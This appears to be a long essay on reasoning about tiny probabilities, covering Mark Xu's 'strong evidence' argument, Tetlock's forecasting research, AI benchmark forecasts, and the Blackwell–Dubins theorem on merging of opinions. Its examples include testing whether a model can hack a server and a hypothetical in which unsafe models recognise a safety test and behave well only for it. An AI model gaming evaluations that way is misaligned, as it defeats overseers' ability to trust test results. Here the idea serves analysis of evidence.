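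A model may do badly on new questions just because they are harder, so the tester should also give both the old and new questions to people or older models and compare the drops in score. New questions that closely imitate the old ones would let a model with leaked answers do well again. Searching the training data for the old questions also helps, although a search for exact wording will miss paraphrases and translations.

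### Strong evidence in daily life

Ordinary evidence can overturn a one-in-a-million probability. In *Strong Evidence is Common*, Xu recalls telling someone who asked his name that it was "Mark Xu". The prior odds that a given person has that name are, generously, 1 to 1,000,000. He guesses that the other person would then have bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence said "Mark Xu". If so, those two words had a likelihood ratio of 20 million, or about 24 bits, where each bit doubles the odds. He thinks the same goes for reading on Wikipedia that a city is a country's capital, or hearing someone say that they can juggle.

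People give false names perhaps one time in 100, but this doesn't limit the evidence to a factor of 100, because the ceiling depends on how often someone who is *not* called Mark Xu would say "Mark Xu". A liar has many names to choose from. If the chance of choosing this one is one in a million, the chance of this particular false answer is one in 100 million, and hearing "Mark Xu" raises the probability that it is the speaker's real name to about 99 percent.

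One reply to Xu's post contrasts his name with that of Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister. Few people have either name, but jokers and liars are much more likely to give the famous one. If one false answer in 100 were "Lee Kuan Yew", the likelihood ratio would be about 10,000, and a prior of one in a million would rise to only 1 percent. The reply uses the philosopher William MacAskill's distinction between claims that are merely unlikely and those that are fishy.

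A better test for a break-in would therefore be to store a random 20-digit number on the server and check whether the model returns it. A log that records only "success" or "failure" can easily record a false success, as the log with the bug did, but no ordinary bug would produce the right 20 digits by chance. The tester would still have to check that the number hadn't leaked some other way, but a single success could then outweigh a prior of one in a million.

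Marcello Herreshoff, in another reply to Xu, argues that very strong evidence more often makes an improbable hypothesis worth considering than makes a plausible one nearly certain. If one person in 1,000 is an identity thief with a perfectly forged driving licence, seeing a licence can raise your confidence that you are talking to Mark Xu from one in a million to 99.9 percent, but no higher. Herreshoff seems right, and this means that extreme confidence that a model can't do something is harder to justify than a quick rise from a tiny prior.

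Satvik Beri, also replying to Xu, says that people become underconfident by rounding strong evidence down to reasonable-looking odds, and overconfident by adding up many small pieces of evidence without allowing for correlations between them. The strength of an observation also depends on which claim it is meant to support. *Weak Evidence is Common* gives the example of someone who answers "no" when asked whether they are evil, which is weak evidence that they are not evil and fairly strong evidence that they speak English. Similarly, a model's fluent account of how it would attack a server is good evidence that it can write about computer security, but much weaker evidence that it can break into the server.

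Claims given a small prior also usually turn out to be false. The stranger who would have given "Mark Xu" one chance in a million would have given similarly low odds to a huge number of other names, and all but one of those names were wrong. Similarly, a forecaster who gives low odds to every specific surprise will be right about most of them. But the forecaster errs if the odds are much lower than the record of such forecasts can justify.

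### Events that experts called impossible

The best-known record of this kind comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). David Epstein's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports that 15 percent of the events these experts declared "impossible or nearly impossible" happened. A review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book with Dan Gardner, gives the same percentage for events with "little or no chance", and reports that about 27 percent of the events experts called sure things failed to happen. People often cite the 15 percent figure as if it covered only events that experts called impossible, but it also includes events they considered nearly impossible. The figure is still high. If "nearly impossible" meant a chance of 5 percent or less, no more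 than about one in 20 of these events should have happened, but three in 20 did.

Some experts made more of these errors than others. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, describe two styles of thinking. "Hedgehogs" applied one big idea to many subjects, while "foxes" drew on many sources and were less sure of themselves. The hedgehogs were less accurate and far more likely to call something "certain" or "impossible", so an expert's use of the word "impossible" was weak evidence that the expert was less accurate.

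According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter summary of *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock also found that forecasters on average gave change and rare events too *much* probability. This is compatible with his finding that events experts called impossible sometimes happened. For example, if experts give 40 of 100 possible events no chance and the other 60 a 40 percent chance, their average forecast is 24 percent. If 6 events in the first group and 12 in the second happen, only 18 percent of all the events occur. The experts have then overestimated change overall, even though 15 percent of their "impossible" events happened. The two findings together therefore don't justify raising every low forecast.

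According to LeCompte's summary, after experts were proved wrong, hedgehogs moved their opinions by 19 percent of the amount that Bayes' rule prescribed, and foxes by 59 percent. If the rule called for a rise from 10 to 60 percent, a typical hedgehog would have stopped just short of 20. So people often update less than the arithmetic at the start of this section requires, and they can keep a probability small after the evidence supports a larger one.

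The study has limits as a guide to expert opinion in general. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that its design gave the experts little reason to be accurate, since Tetlock had promised them anonymity and there were no public winners or losers. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* (Collins) reports the economist Bryan Caplan's complaint that Tetlock was harder on the experts than they deserved. The 15 percent figure also depends on the choice of questions, and would have been lower if the study had asked about events as improbable as Belgium invading Brazil.

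Forecasters did much better when they were judged on accuracy. From 2011 an American intelligence agency ran a tournament with more than 200 questions about world affairs, which Tetlock's team won. Tetlock and colleagues report that the team's members were about as free of overconfidence as weather forecasters. The team put its most accurate 2 percent into elite groups of "superforecasters", who kept their lead the following year. A low probability from people with that record deserves more weight than one from a pundit, at least on the kinds of questions they had practised.

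Low odds also need a time limit, because small chances build up over the years just as they do over repeated attempts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) give the example of a 1 percent chance of nuclear war each year in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. If the years are independent, the chance of a war within a century is 63.4 percent. Someone who applies the yearly figure to the whole century will therefore call a war very unlikely when their own estimate implies that it is more likely than not.

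### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The forecasting tournament most directly relevant to AI ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity and related developments. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

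One forecasting question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3 percent and domain experts 8.6 percent. Three other questions concerned benchmarks: MATH (contest problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

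| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The logarithmic rule is a common way to grade such forecasts. If a forecaster gave probability *p* to what actually happened, the penalty is −log₂ *p*, which can be read as bits of surprise. The penalty is 1 bit for an outcome forecast at 50 percent and 2 bits for one forecast at 25 percent. The forecasting site Metaculus uses a rescaled version. The intelligence tournament instead used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better for both the logarithmic penalty and the Brier score.

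| Forecast of Olympiad gold | Bits if it happens | Bits if it doesn't | Brier score if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | infinite | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2.3% | 5.4 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| 8.6% | 3.5 | 0.13 | 0.84 |

On the Brier score, a forecaster who had said 0 percent would have done only slightly worse than the superforecasters. On the logarithmic rule, the penalty is infinite, and no number of later successes could make up for it. If the event had not happened, saying 0 instead of 2.3 percent would have improved the forecaster's score by only 0.03 bits. The logarithmic rule seems better for judging claims of impossibility, because Bayes' rule also permanently rules out a hypothesis that gave zero probability to something that happened.

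The rule penalizes a forecast of 2.3 percent much less. The gap between the two groups' scores is 1.9 bits, which is a likelihood ratio of 3.7 (8.6 divided by 2.3). A reader who had thought the superforecasters four times as likely as the experts to be the better guide to AI should now think the two about equally likely. If the gold had not been won, the superforecasters would have scored better. Across many questions with these same two forecasts, they would score better overall as long as fewer than about one event in 21 happened.

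Taken together, the four AI outcomes should favor the experts over the superforecasters by well under 65 to 1, the ratio that comes from multiplying each group's four probabilities (about one in 500 for the experts and about one in 32,000 for the superforecasters). Multiplying is only right for independent questions, and somebody who underestimated how fast AI would improve would have missed all four for that one reason.

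Earlier forecasts of the same kind add some evidence. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI benchmark scores in 2021 and graded them over the next two years. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), he recalls that the first year's scores on MATH and other tests were far into the upper tail of what forecasters had expected, and that he had underestimated progress himself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, while superforecasters still guessed too low. Steinhardt's second round included forecasts from the 2022 tournament, so the two records overlap. Even so, the errors were in the same direction across several years, which is hard to attribute to bad luck.

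The tournament's other results do not support a general rule that cautious forecasters are less accurate. Superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines for capturing carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million and 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less progress than the experts, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate here. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

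Predicting no change also worked well. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters beat neither an algorithm that always predicted no change nor one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned improbable events that did not happen. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm. The two algorithms would have made very different forecasts for AI benchmarks, because scores had been rising for years. A sceptic who defends a low forecast by saying that most predicted revolutions never come should first check whether the quantity in question has been stable.

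We also can't tell from the tournament whom to believe about catastrophe. The institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks and found correlations close to zero. Forecasters who doubted the Olympiad gold may still be right that AI is unlikely to cause a disaster.

The forecasters may soon be AI models. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' work, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It says that language models have not matched superforecasters for its own clients, though on a small sample. Even if overall accuracy were equal, we wouldn't know how well either group judges odds of 1 or 2 percent, because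 a forecaster can be badly wrong about those and still have a good average if such questions are few.

More of the 2022 forecasts will be resolved in 2030. One question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then the existence of artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and domain experts 9 percent. If he does, the penalties will be 6.6 bits for the superforecasters and 3.5 bits for the experts.

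## When shared evidence brings opinions together, and when it cannot

Bayes' rule governs how people revise their credences but lets them start with almost any credences, so two people can apply it correctly to the same evidence and still disagree. Critics have complained that this makes Bayesian statistics too subjective for science. According to *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, the statistician L. J. Savage answered that science is objective when people who share evidence come to agree about the truth, and he found conditions under which Bayesians can be almost certain that they will. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general theorem. *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (Parmigiani 2012) summarizes it as showing that rational people who are "not too opinionated" will agree once they have enough data in common. Whether people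 are too opinionated depends on which events they give a probability of zero.

### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Suppose Petra and Quinn watch the same endless series of observations, such as coin tosses. Before it starts, Petra assigns a probability P(A) to every event A whose outcome the series determines, and Quinn assigns a probability Q(A). Some of these events concern the near future, like the first three tosses landing heads. Others concern the whole series, like the share of heads converging to exactly 0.3, and no finite number of tosses can decide them.

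Q is *absolutely continuous* with respect to P if, for every event A,

P(A) = 0 implies Q(A) = 0

In other words, Petra doesn't rule out anything that Quinn thinks has a chance of happening, though Quinn may rule out things that Petra allows.

The theorem also needs a measure of how far apart two people are. The *total variation distance* is the largest gap between their probabilities for any single event:

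d(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A

If Petra gives rain, snow and dry weather probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and Quinn gives them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the distance between their opinions is 0.2. Their probabilities for rain differ by 0.2, and their probabilities for any other event differ by no more than that. A distance of 0 means that they agree about every event, and a distance of 1 means that Quinn is certain of some event that Petra rules out.

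Let d_n be the distance between their probabilities for the entire future after both have conditioned on the first *n* observations. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, states the theorem that if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then d_n goes to zero with Q-probability 1. Quinn can therefore be certain in advance that they will come to agree about the entire future, which is called *merging of opinions*. For Petra to be certain of it as well, P must also be absolutely continuous with respect to Q.

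The proof uses the likelihood ratio between the two people. Let Z_n be the probability that Quinn gave to the first *n* observations, divided by the probability that Petra gave them. If Quinn thought the record so far was twice as probable as Petra did, Z_n is 2. The next observation *x* multiplies the ratio by Q(*x* given the past) / P(*x* given the past). To find the factor Petra expects, we weight each possible factor by P(*x* given the past) and add the results. The P terms cancel, leaving the sum of Quinn's probabilities for the next observation, which is 1. So Petra always expects the next ratio to equal the present one. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property, such as a gambler's fortune in a fair game, a *martingale*.

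In a fair game, a fortune that can't fall below zero has to settle toward a single value. If it kept swinging between 1 and 2, someone could repeatedly buy in at 1 and sell out at 2, but nobody can make a reliable profit from a fair game. Joseph Doob turned this idea into a theorem, which implies that Z_n approaches some finite limit Z with P-probability 1.

Absolute continuity now guarantees that Z converts one person's probabilities into the other's, because Quinn's probability for any event equals Petra's average of Z over that event (counting Z as zero where the event doesn't happen). It follows that Quinn gives zero probability to Z being zero. The distance after *n* observations then has a simple formula:

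d_n = (Petra's current expectation of |Z − Z_n|) / (2 × Z_n)

The numerator goes to zero as Z_n approaches Z. Rare but enormous values of Z could keep the average up, so the full proof deals with those separately. The denominator approaches a positive number with Q-probability 1, so the distance goes to zero. Any disagreement about the future amounts to an expectation that the likelihood ratio will still change, so the disagreement disappears as the ratio settles.

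*The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) calls the usual proof elegant but unintuitive and replaces it with a series of bets. Suppose Quinn thinks there is some chance that the two will keep disagreeing by at least some fixed amount forever. Whenever they disagree by that much, they can agree on a bet from which each expects to gain £1, and when that bet is settled they make another. If this goes on forever, the law of large numbers makes each certain of averaging a £1 profit per bet from the other. Quinn therefore gives a positive probability to Petra losing an average of £1 a bet forever, while Petra gives it zero probability, so Q is not absolutely continuous with respect to P.

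### Two pairs of people and a coin

QuantEcon simulates a sceptic and an optimist who watch a coin that lands heads 65 percent of the time. The sceptic's starting credences follow a Beta(1,8) distribution, as if they had already seen one head and eight tails, which gives heads a probability of 1/9 on the first toss. The optimist starts with Beta(8,1), as if they had seen eight heads and one tail, which gives heads a probability of 8/9. The distance between these starting distributions is 0.99. For instance, the sceptic gives a 0.4 percent chance that heads will make up more than half of all tosses in the long run, while the optimist gives it 99.6 percent.

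After 600 tosses, of which 64.3 percent were heads, the distance is down to 0.23. The forecasts for the next toss are much closer, with the sceptic giving heads a 63.5 percent chance and the optimist 64.7 percent. The distance is larger because it covers every event, not only the next toss. For example, the sceptic gives about a 38 percent chance that the long-run share of heads will exceed 64.1 percent, while the optimist gives about 62 percent.

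The theorem doesn't apply to this coin. Both people spread their credence smoothly over all biases, so both assign probability zero to a bias of exactly 0.65, and a result that holds "with Q-probability 1" can fail in cases to which Quinn assigns probability zero. Their opinions converge because of a different result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which both posteriors approach the same bell curve around the observed share of heads. To illustrate Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, QuantEcon drew 80 biases at random from the sceptic's prior and tossed a simulated coin with each. The average distance was 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000.

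Now suppose two people are each certain of the coin's exact bias, which one puts at 0.30 and the other at 0.75. Both give every finite run of tosses a positive probability. The first, for example, gives 20 heads in a row about one chance in 29 billion. But the first is certain that the share of heads will settle at 0.30 and the second that it will settle at 0.75, so the distance between them starts at 1 and stays there. Like the scientist who treated 100 zeros in a row as tosses of a fair coin, they condition on every toss but learn nothing from it, so their forecasts for the next toss also stay 0.45 apart.

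Each head multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.75 / 0.30 = 2.5, and each tail multiplies it by 0.25 / 0.70, or about 0.36. The person who is certain that the chance of heads is 0.30 expects an average factor of exactly 1, but is also certain that the ratio will approach zero. The average ratio stays at 1 only because increasingly rare records have increasingly large ratios. The proof fails at the step where it uses the ratio's limit to convert one person's probabilities into the other's, because a limit of zero can't do that.

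The two could also bet in the way Miller and Sanchirico describe. If the person certain of 0.75 collects £2.11 from the other for each head and pays £2.33 for each tail, both expect to gain £1 a toss. If the coin's true bias is 0.65, the person certain of 0.30 would lose about 56p a toss on average and would attribute the entire loss to bad luck.

A distance of 1 can be less serious than this. Someone who knows that the bias is exactly 0.65 stays at a distance of 1 from QuantEcon's sceptic and optimist, however many tosses they see, because the sceptic and optimist give zero probability to that exact value. But the sceptic's and optimist's forecasts for the next toss still approach 0.65.

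### A grain of truth, and agreement about the near future

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer used the theorem in 1993 to argue that players in an endlessly repeated game will learn to predict one another. They supported its main assumption with a stronger and simpler one, that a player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth". If Q is the true process, Petra's beliefs contain a grain of truth when

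P = λQ + (1 − λ)R

where λ is above zero and R is any other set of probabilities. Whatever Q gives a positive probability, P then does too.

The grain can be very small, since enough evidence can overturn even a one-in-a-million prior. If the person who was certain of 0.30 had moved just one millionth of their credence to 0.75, the other person would have expected the two of them to agree.

Miller and Sanchirico object that the assumption is reasonable only when the candidate hypotheses can be listed. A person can give some positive weight to every hypothesis on a list, even an endless one. But there are far too many possible processes to list, so the truth has to fall within a set that people chose before seeing any data. They think choosing a set that contains the truth takes a great deal of knowledge, so the assumption already includes much of the learning it is supposed to explain. This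 objection seems right for an arbitrary process, but it has less force where there are only a few serious hypotheses, as is often the case when people argue about AI.

*Weak and strong merging of opinions* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1992) also studies less demanding kinds of agreement. In *weak merging*, people come to agree about the next observation, or about any fixed number of coming observations, but not necessarily about the whole future. QuantEcon gives an example of weak merging without full merging. Two people forecast a yearly measurement with random noise of standard deviation 1. One always expects an average of 0, and the other expects 2/√*m* in year *m*. In year 100 their expectations differ by 0.2, and the distance between their forecasts for that year is only about 0.08. Their distance over the whole future is still 1, because the gaps shrink so slowly that anyone who pooled enough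 years of data could tell for certain who was right. If the second person had expected 2/*m* instead, the gaps would shrink fast enough for full merging, and the distance over the whole future would be about 0.08 after 100 years.

Weak merging is enough for most practical purposes, since people usually need forecasts for the next few years, but it is not enough to settle claims about what AI will *never* do. Two analysts could come to forecast each year's test scores almost identically and still disagree as much as possible about whether progress will ever stop.

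Weak merging also needs less initial agreement. In *Compatible Measures and Merging*, Lehrer and Smorodinsky define a slightly weaker version, in which people come to agree about the near future at nearly all times. They show that this often happens without absolute continuity, for example when one person's probabilities are spread around the other's. Full merging, however, requires absolute continuity. Zaffora Blando notes in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* that Kalai and Lehrer proved the converse of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, so if Quinn is right to be certain of full merging, Q must be absolutely continuous with respect to P.

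### Consensus or polarization

Nielsen and Stewart worked out what happens when absolute continuity holds only in part. Quinn's probabilities can always be written as a mixture:

Q = δQ₁ + (1 − δ)Q₂

Here Q₁ is absolutely continuous with respect to P, while Q₂ gives probability 1 to some event that P gives probability 0. Nielsen and Stewart call δ the degree to which Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P. Under their law, if the two people share evidence in a sense explained below, Quinn gives probability δ to the distance going to 0 and probability 1 − δ to it going to 1. So Quinn can't coherently expect the distance to settle at 0.6 or to swing back and forth forever.

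The proof models Quinn as tossing a coin with bias δ to decide which part of the mixture to follow. Under Q₁, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies, and Quinn's and Petra's opinions merge. Under Q₂, Quinn is sure of an event that Petra rules out, and conditioning can't change either opinion about it.

Suppose a sceptic is certain that AI progress will level off, and a colleague gives this a probability of 20 percent. Once a year they check whether any AI system has set a new record on tests that both accept. They count progress as having levelled off if the records eventually stop for good. They also agree on the chance of a record each year. If progress is going to level off, the chance is 1/4 in the first year, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third, and so on, which falls fast enough that the records are certain to stop. If it is not, the chance is one half every year.

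The colleague rules out nothing that the sceptic considers possible, so the sceptic is certain that they will end up agreeing. The colleague's probabilities are absolutely continuous with respect to the sceptic's only to degree 0.2, so the colleague gives a 20 percent probability to eventual agreement and an 80 percent probability to permanent, total disagreement. At any time, the distance between their probabilities equals the colleague's current probability that the records will go on forever.

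The table gives that distance after two possible histories, alongside the distance between the colleague and a more cautious sceptic who starts 99.9 percent sure that progress will level off.

| Evidence so far | Distance, sceptic certain | Distance, sceptic 99.9% sure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A record in each of 5 years | 0.99998 | 0.06 |
| No record in 10 years | 0.007 | 0.007 |

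Five records in a row are 16,200 times more probable if progress is not going to level off than if it is. After seeing them, the cautious sceptic's confidence in a plateau falls from 99.9 percent to about 6 percent, close to the colleague's. The certain sceptic treats them as luck and gives a sixth record one chance in 49. No number of records can contradict this person, because the plateau may always be about to begin. If the records stop, it makes almost no difference which sceptic the colleague was arguing with.

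For the law to apply, Petra must give a positive probability to any finite record of evidence that Quinn thinks could occur, so that she can condition on whatever Quinn learns. The evidence must also keep growing and eventually settle every event in question. The example meets these conditions because the sceptic never gives a new record zero probability. If the sceptic had ruled out new records after the third year, updating on one in the fourth would have meant dividing zero by zero, and the law would no longer apply. It also wouldn't apply if the sceptic refused to accept the tests, or if the colleague worked at an AI company and had seen results that the sceptic hadn't.

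### Whether people start out close enough

Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality doesn't require absolute continuity, so reasonable people may not meet the theorem's condition. They add that such a requirement would be hard even to state. Absolute continuity relates one person's probabilities to another's, so a rule would have to specify whose probabilities everyone else's should be absolutely continuous with respect to. When there are uncountably many possible outcomes, no single set of probabilities could serve as that standard for everyone.

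The condition is easy to meet with a finite number of outcomes, where people only have to give each one a positive probability, so it can look harmless. Miller and Sanchirico warn against carrying this intuition over to endless sequences. Someone who treats every sequence of heads and tails alike is certain that the coin is fair, and so that the share of heads will settle at one half, even though treating them alike may seem open-minded.

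The condition can fail when two people's probabilities are very close and hold when they are far apart. In an example from Nielsen and Stewart, one person gives an event a probability of zero and another gives it one in a million, which breaks absolute continuity. Credences of 0.99 and 0.01 don't break it. In an argument about AI, an optimist and a pessimist who are both slightly unsure therefore have better prospects of agreement than two people who almost agree when one of them is certain.

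The philosopher John Earman considered the idea that assigning probability zero to the same things is part of what defines a scientific community, so that people who rule out different things belong to different communities. Nielsen and Stewart reply that scientists would then meet this condition by definition, and we would learn nothing about whether actual groups of researchers rule out the same things.

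*Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, a later paper by Miller and Sanchirico (1997), goes further. They prove that if two people's priors are drawn at random, the chance that they will come to agree even about the next observation is zero, and each person will almost surely be certain of something that the other rules out. A prior over endless sequences of ones and zeros amounts to a separate forecast for every possible history. If we fill in those forecasts at random for two people, there is no reason for them to match better after a long history than after a short one. The result doesn't depend on the forecasts being unrelated. For example, if everyone is certain of some exact bias for a coin, and the biases are spread evenly over the population, the chance that two people picked the same one is also zero.

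This proves that conditioning by itself doesn't produce agreement, but it is a weaker guide to how often people will agree, because nobody draws their beliefs at random. Researchers who disagree about AI have mostly learned the same statistics and read many of the same papers, and few of them are certain of an exact number. When people are unsure of a coin's bias and spread their credence over all the possibilities, their opinions do merge, as the sceptic's and the optimist's did. Miller and Sanchirico accept that some restrictions on beliefs produce agreement, but they want theorists to base those restrictions on evidence about how people think instead of presenting them as technicalities.

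Zaffora Blando gives one account of what people need to have in common for their opinions to merge. She considers people whose probabilities a computer could calculate. A sequence is *algorithmically random* relative to such a person's prior if it obeys all the statistical laws of a certain kind that the prior implies and that a computer could in a sense specify. One such law is that the share of heads settles at the value expected under the prior. She proves that if two people agree on which sequences are random, their opinions will merge, under all but one of the main definitions of randomness. This condition is easier to interpret than absolute continuity, because it means that the two expect the same large-scale regularities in nature. It is still a substantial assumption, and the people certain of 0.30 and 0.75 don't meet it. Neither do the certain sceptic and the colleague, who disagree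 about such a regularity.

### Certain by whose lights?

The theorem's conclusion holds "with Q-probability 1", which means that Quinn is certain of it but doesn't guarantee that it will happen. Earman, whom Nielsen and Stewart quote, called "almost surely" a "rug under which some unpleasant facts are swept". Clark Glymour made a similar complaint about theorems on Bayesians converging to the truth. He wrote that these theorems show only that Bayesians are certain they will find the truth, not that they will find it.

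In the AI example, the sceptic applies the theorem correctly and is certain that the two will eventually agree. But this follows from the sceptic's certainty that progress will level off, so it gives the colleague no reason to expect agreement.

Gordon Belot thinks such theorems are a liability for Bayesians, because they rule out reasonable modesty about one's own chances of success. His argument, which *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* examines, uses a topological definition of a small set of sequences. A set is *nowhere dense* if every opening run of tosses can be extended to a longer run that begins no sequence in the set. Topologists also count a set as small if it combines countably many nowhere dense sets. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair gives probability 1 to the share of heads settling at one half, yet the sequences in which it does so form a topologically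 small set. Belot argues that the sequences on which a Bayesian fails can likewise have probability zero and still be topologically large.

Topological size is a poor guide to what to expect, though, because it ignores how probable the continuations are. By this standard, we should be surprised whenever the proportion of heads in a long series of coin tosses settles near one half. Earman and Glymour's simpler complaint seems stronger because it doesn't require a rival idea of size, only someone who doesn't share Quinn's probabilities.

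Some recent work tries to identify which particular sequences of observations lead people to agree. *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2026) characterizes two standard kinds of random sequence by how forecasts behave along them. Along these sequences, forecasters who start out suitably related come to agree about the next observation quickly enough that their disagreements add up to a finite total. This replaces "almost every sequence" with a definite set. But a sequence is random only relative to someone's probabilities, so a critic can still question whose probabilities should define the set.

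### Disagreement about what the evidence means

Two people can agree completely about future test results and still disagree about what the results show. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) study people trying to learn whether a claim is true from a series of signals. In the standard model, each person knows how often each signal will occur if the claim is true and how often if it is false. They find that a tiny amount of doubt about those frequencies can produce large and permanent disagreement.

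Say a company runs a hacking test on a model every day, and Ann and Ben both start with a credence of 50 percent that the model has real hacking skill. Both are nearly sure that an unskilled model would pass 20 percent of the time. Ann is nearly sure that a skilled model would pass 70 percent of the time, and Ben is nearly sure it would pass 80 percent. Over several years the pass rate settles at 70 percent. Ann concludes that the model is skilled. Ben has to choose between two explanations he considered unlikely: the test is harder for skilled models than he thought, or it is much easier for unskilled ones, perhaps because the answers leaked. If he had considered a 70 percent pass rate four times as probable for an unskilled model as for a skilled one, his credence in skill falls to 20 percent. More results from the same test won't change it, because he already knows the pass rate.

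Being more confident in his original picture wouldn't have helped Ben. If both of the unlikely explanations had been ten times less probable, the ratio between them would still have been four to one, so the disagreement need not shrink as the doubt does. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for every standard model, there is some way of adding vanishingly small doubts that leaves each person nearly certain both of learning the truth and of a lasting disagreement with the other. This can happen even when the two expect the same pass rates, as long as their small doubts have different shapes.

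Only some kinds of doubt about a test make agreement fragile. In one family of examples, agreement is fragile if the probabilities people assign to pass rates fall slowly as those rates get further from what they expected, and robust if the probabilities fall as fast as the tails of a bell curve. Few people could say which of these describes their own doubts.

The paper is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins. The people it describes give some probability to every pass rate, so absolute continuity holds and their forecasts of future results merge. When their doubts are small enough, they also nearly agree about the underlying fact for a long middle period, before finer details of the data lead them to disagree. But the paper probably describes disputes about AI better than any of the other criticisms, because the two sides often accept the same scores and argue about whether those scores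 reflect real ability. A different kind of test might settle that argument, if both sides agree beforehand on what its results would mean.

Shared evidence can also push people apart in the short run. Nielsen and Stewart show that this happens whenever the person who is already more confident in a claim thinks the evidence is more likely if the claim is true, and the other person thinks it is more likely if the claim is false. Suppose one reviewer gives a 60 percent chance that a model is safe and another gives 40 percent, and the model then gets a perfect score on a safety test. The first reviewer thinks a safe model has a 90 percent chance of a perfect score and an unsafe one 45 percent. The second suspects that unsafe models recognise the test and behave well for it, so this reviewer puts the chance of a perfect score at 90 percent for an unsafe model and 60 percent for a safe one. If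 both apply Bayes' rule correctly, the first reviewer's credence that the model is safe rises to 75 percent and the second's falls to 31 percent, which more than doubles the gap between them.

### How long agreement takes

The theorem concerns a limit, so no disagreement after finitely many observations can contradict it. The distance also need not fall with every observation. In a small QuantEcon example, the expected distance under Quinn's probabilities rises from 0.20 to 0.23 after the first observation, then falls to zero after the second. A few weeks of reading and discussion, as in an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, may therefore leave two people no closer even if they would eventually agree.

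For the sceptic and the optimist watching a coin, QuantEcon derives an approximate rate. Once there have been plenty of both heads and tails, the distance after *n* tosses of a coin with bias *p* is about

7 / √(2π × *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*))

Halving the distance takes four times as many tosses. With a bias of 0.65, reducing the distance to 0.1 takes about 3,400 tosses.

Opinions converge far more slowly when the event is rare. The slowest of QuantEcon's 80 simulated coins all landed heads less than 0.4 percent of the time, a rate the optimist had considered extremely improbable. By the same formula, a coin that lands heads once in 1,000 tosses needs about 780,000 tosses to bring the distance down to 0.1. Two people who initially disagree this much about how often an AI system fails dangerously would need a similar number of independent trials if the true rate were one in 1,000, and more if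 it were lower.

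## Why a proof of impossibility is only as certain as its premises

Nobody can run hundreds of thousands of trials of a catastrophe, so people who want to rule one out usually rely on theory. They calculate that its chance is one in a billion, or they prove that it can't happen. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a result holds only if the argument for it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

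P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of X at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw, and if it does, X has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The total is

P(X) = 10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 1.001 × 10^-6

This is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a stronger result from the same argument would hardly lower the total. Even if the report had proved X impossible, making the first term zero, the total would still be one in a million.

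The hardest number to choose is P(X given not-A), the credence a reader would have in X after learning that the argument had failed. It need not be zero, because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, and it depends on the reader's other evidence.

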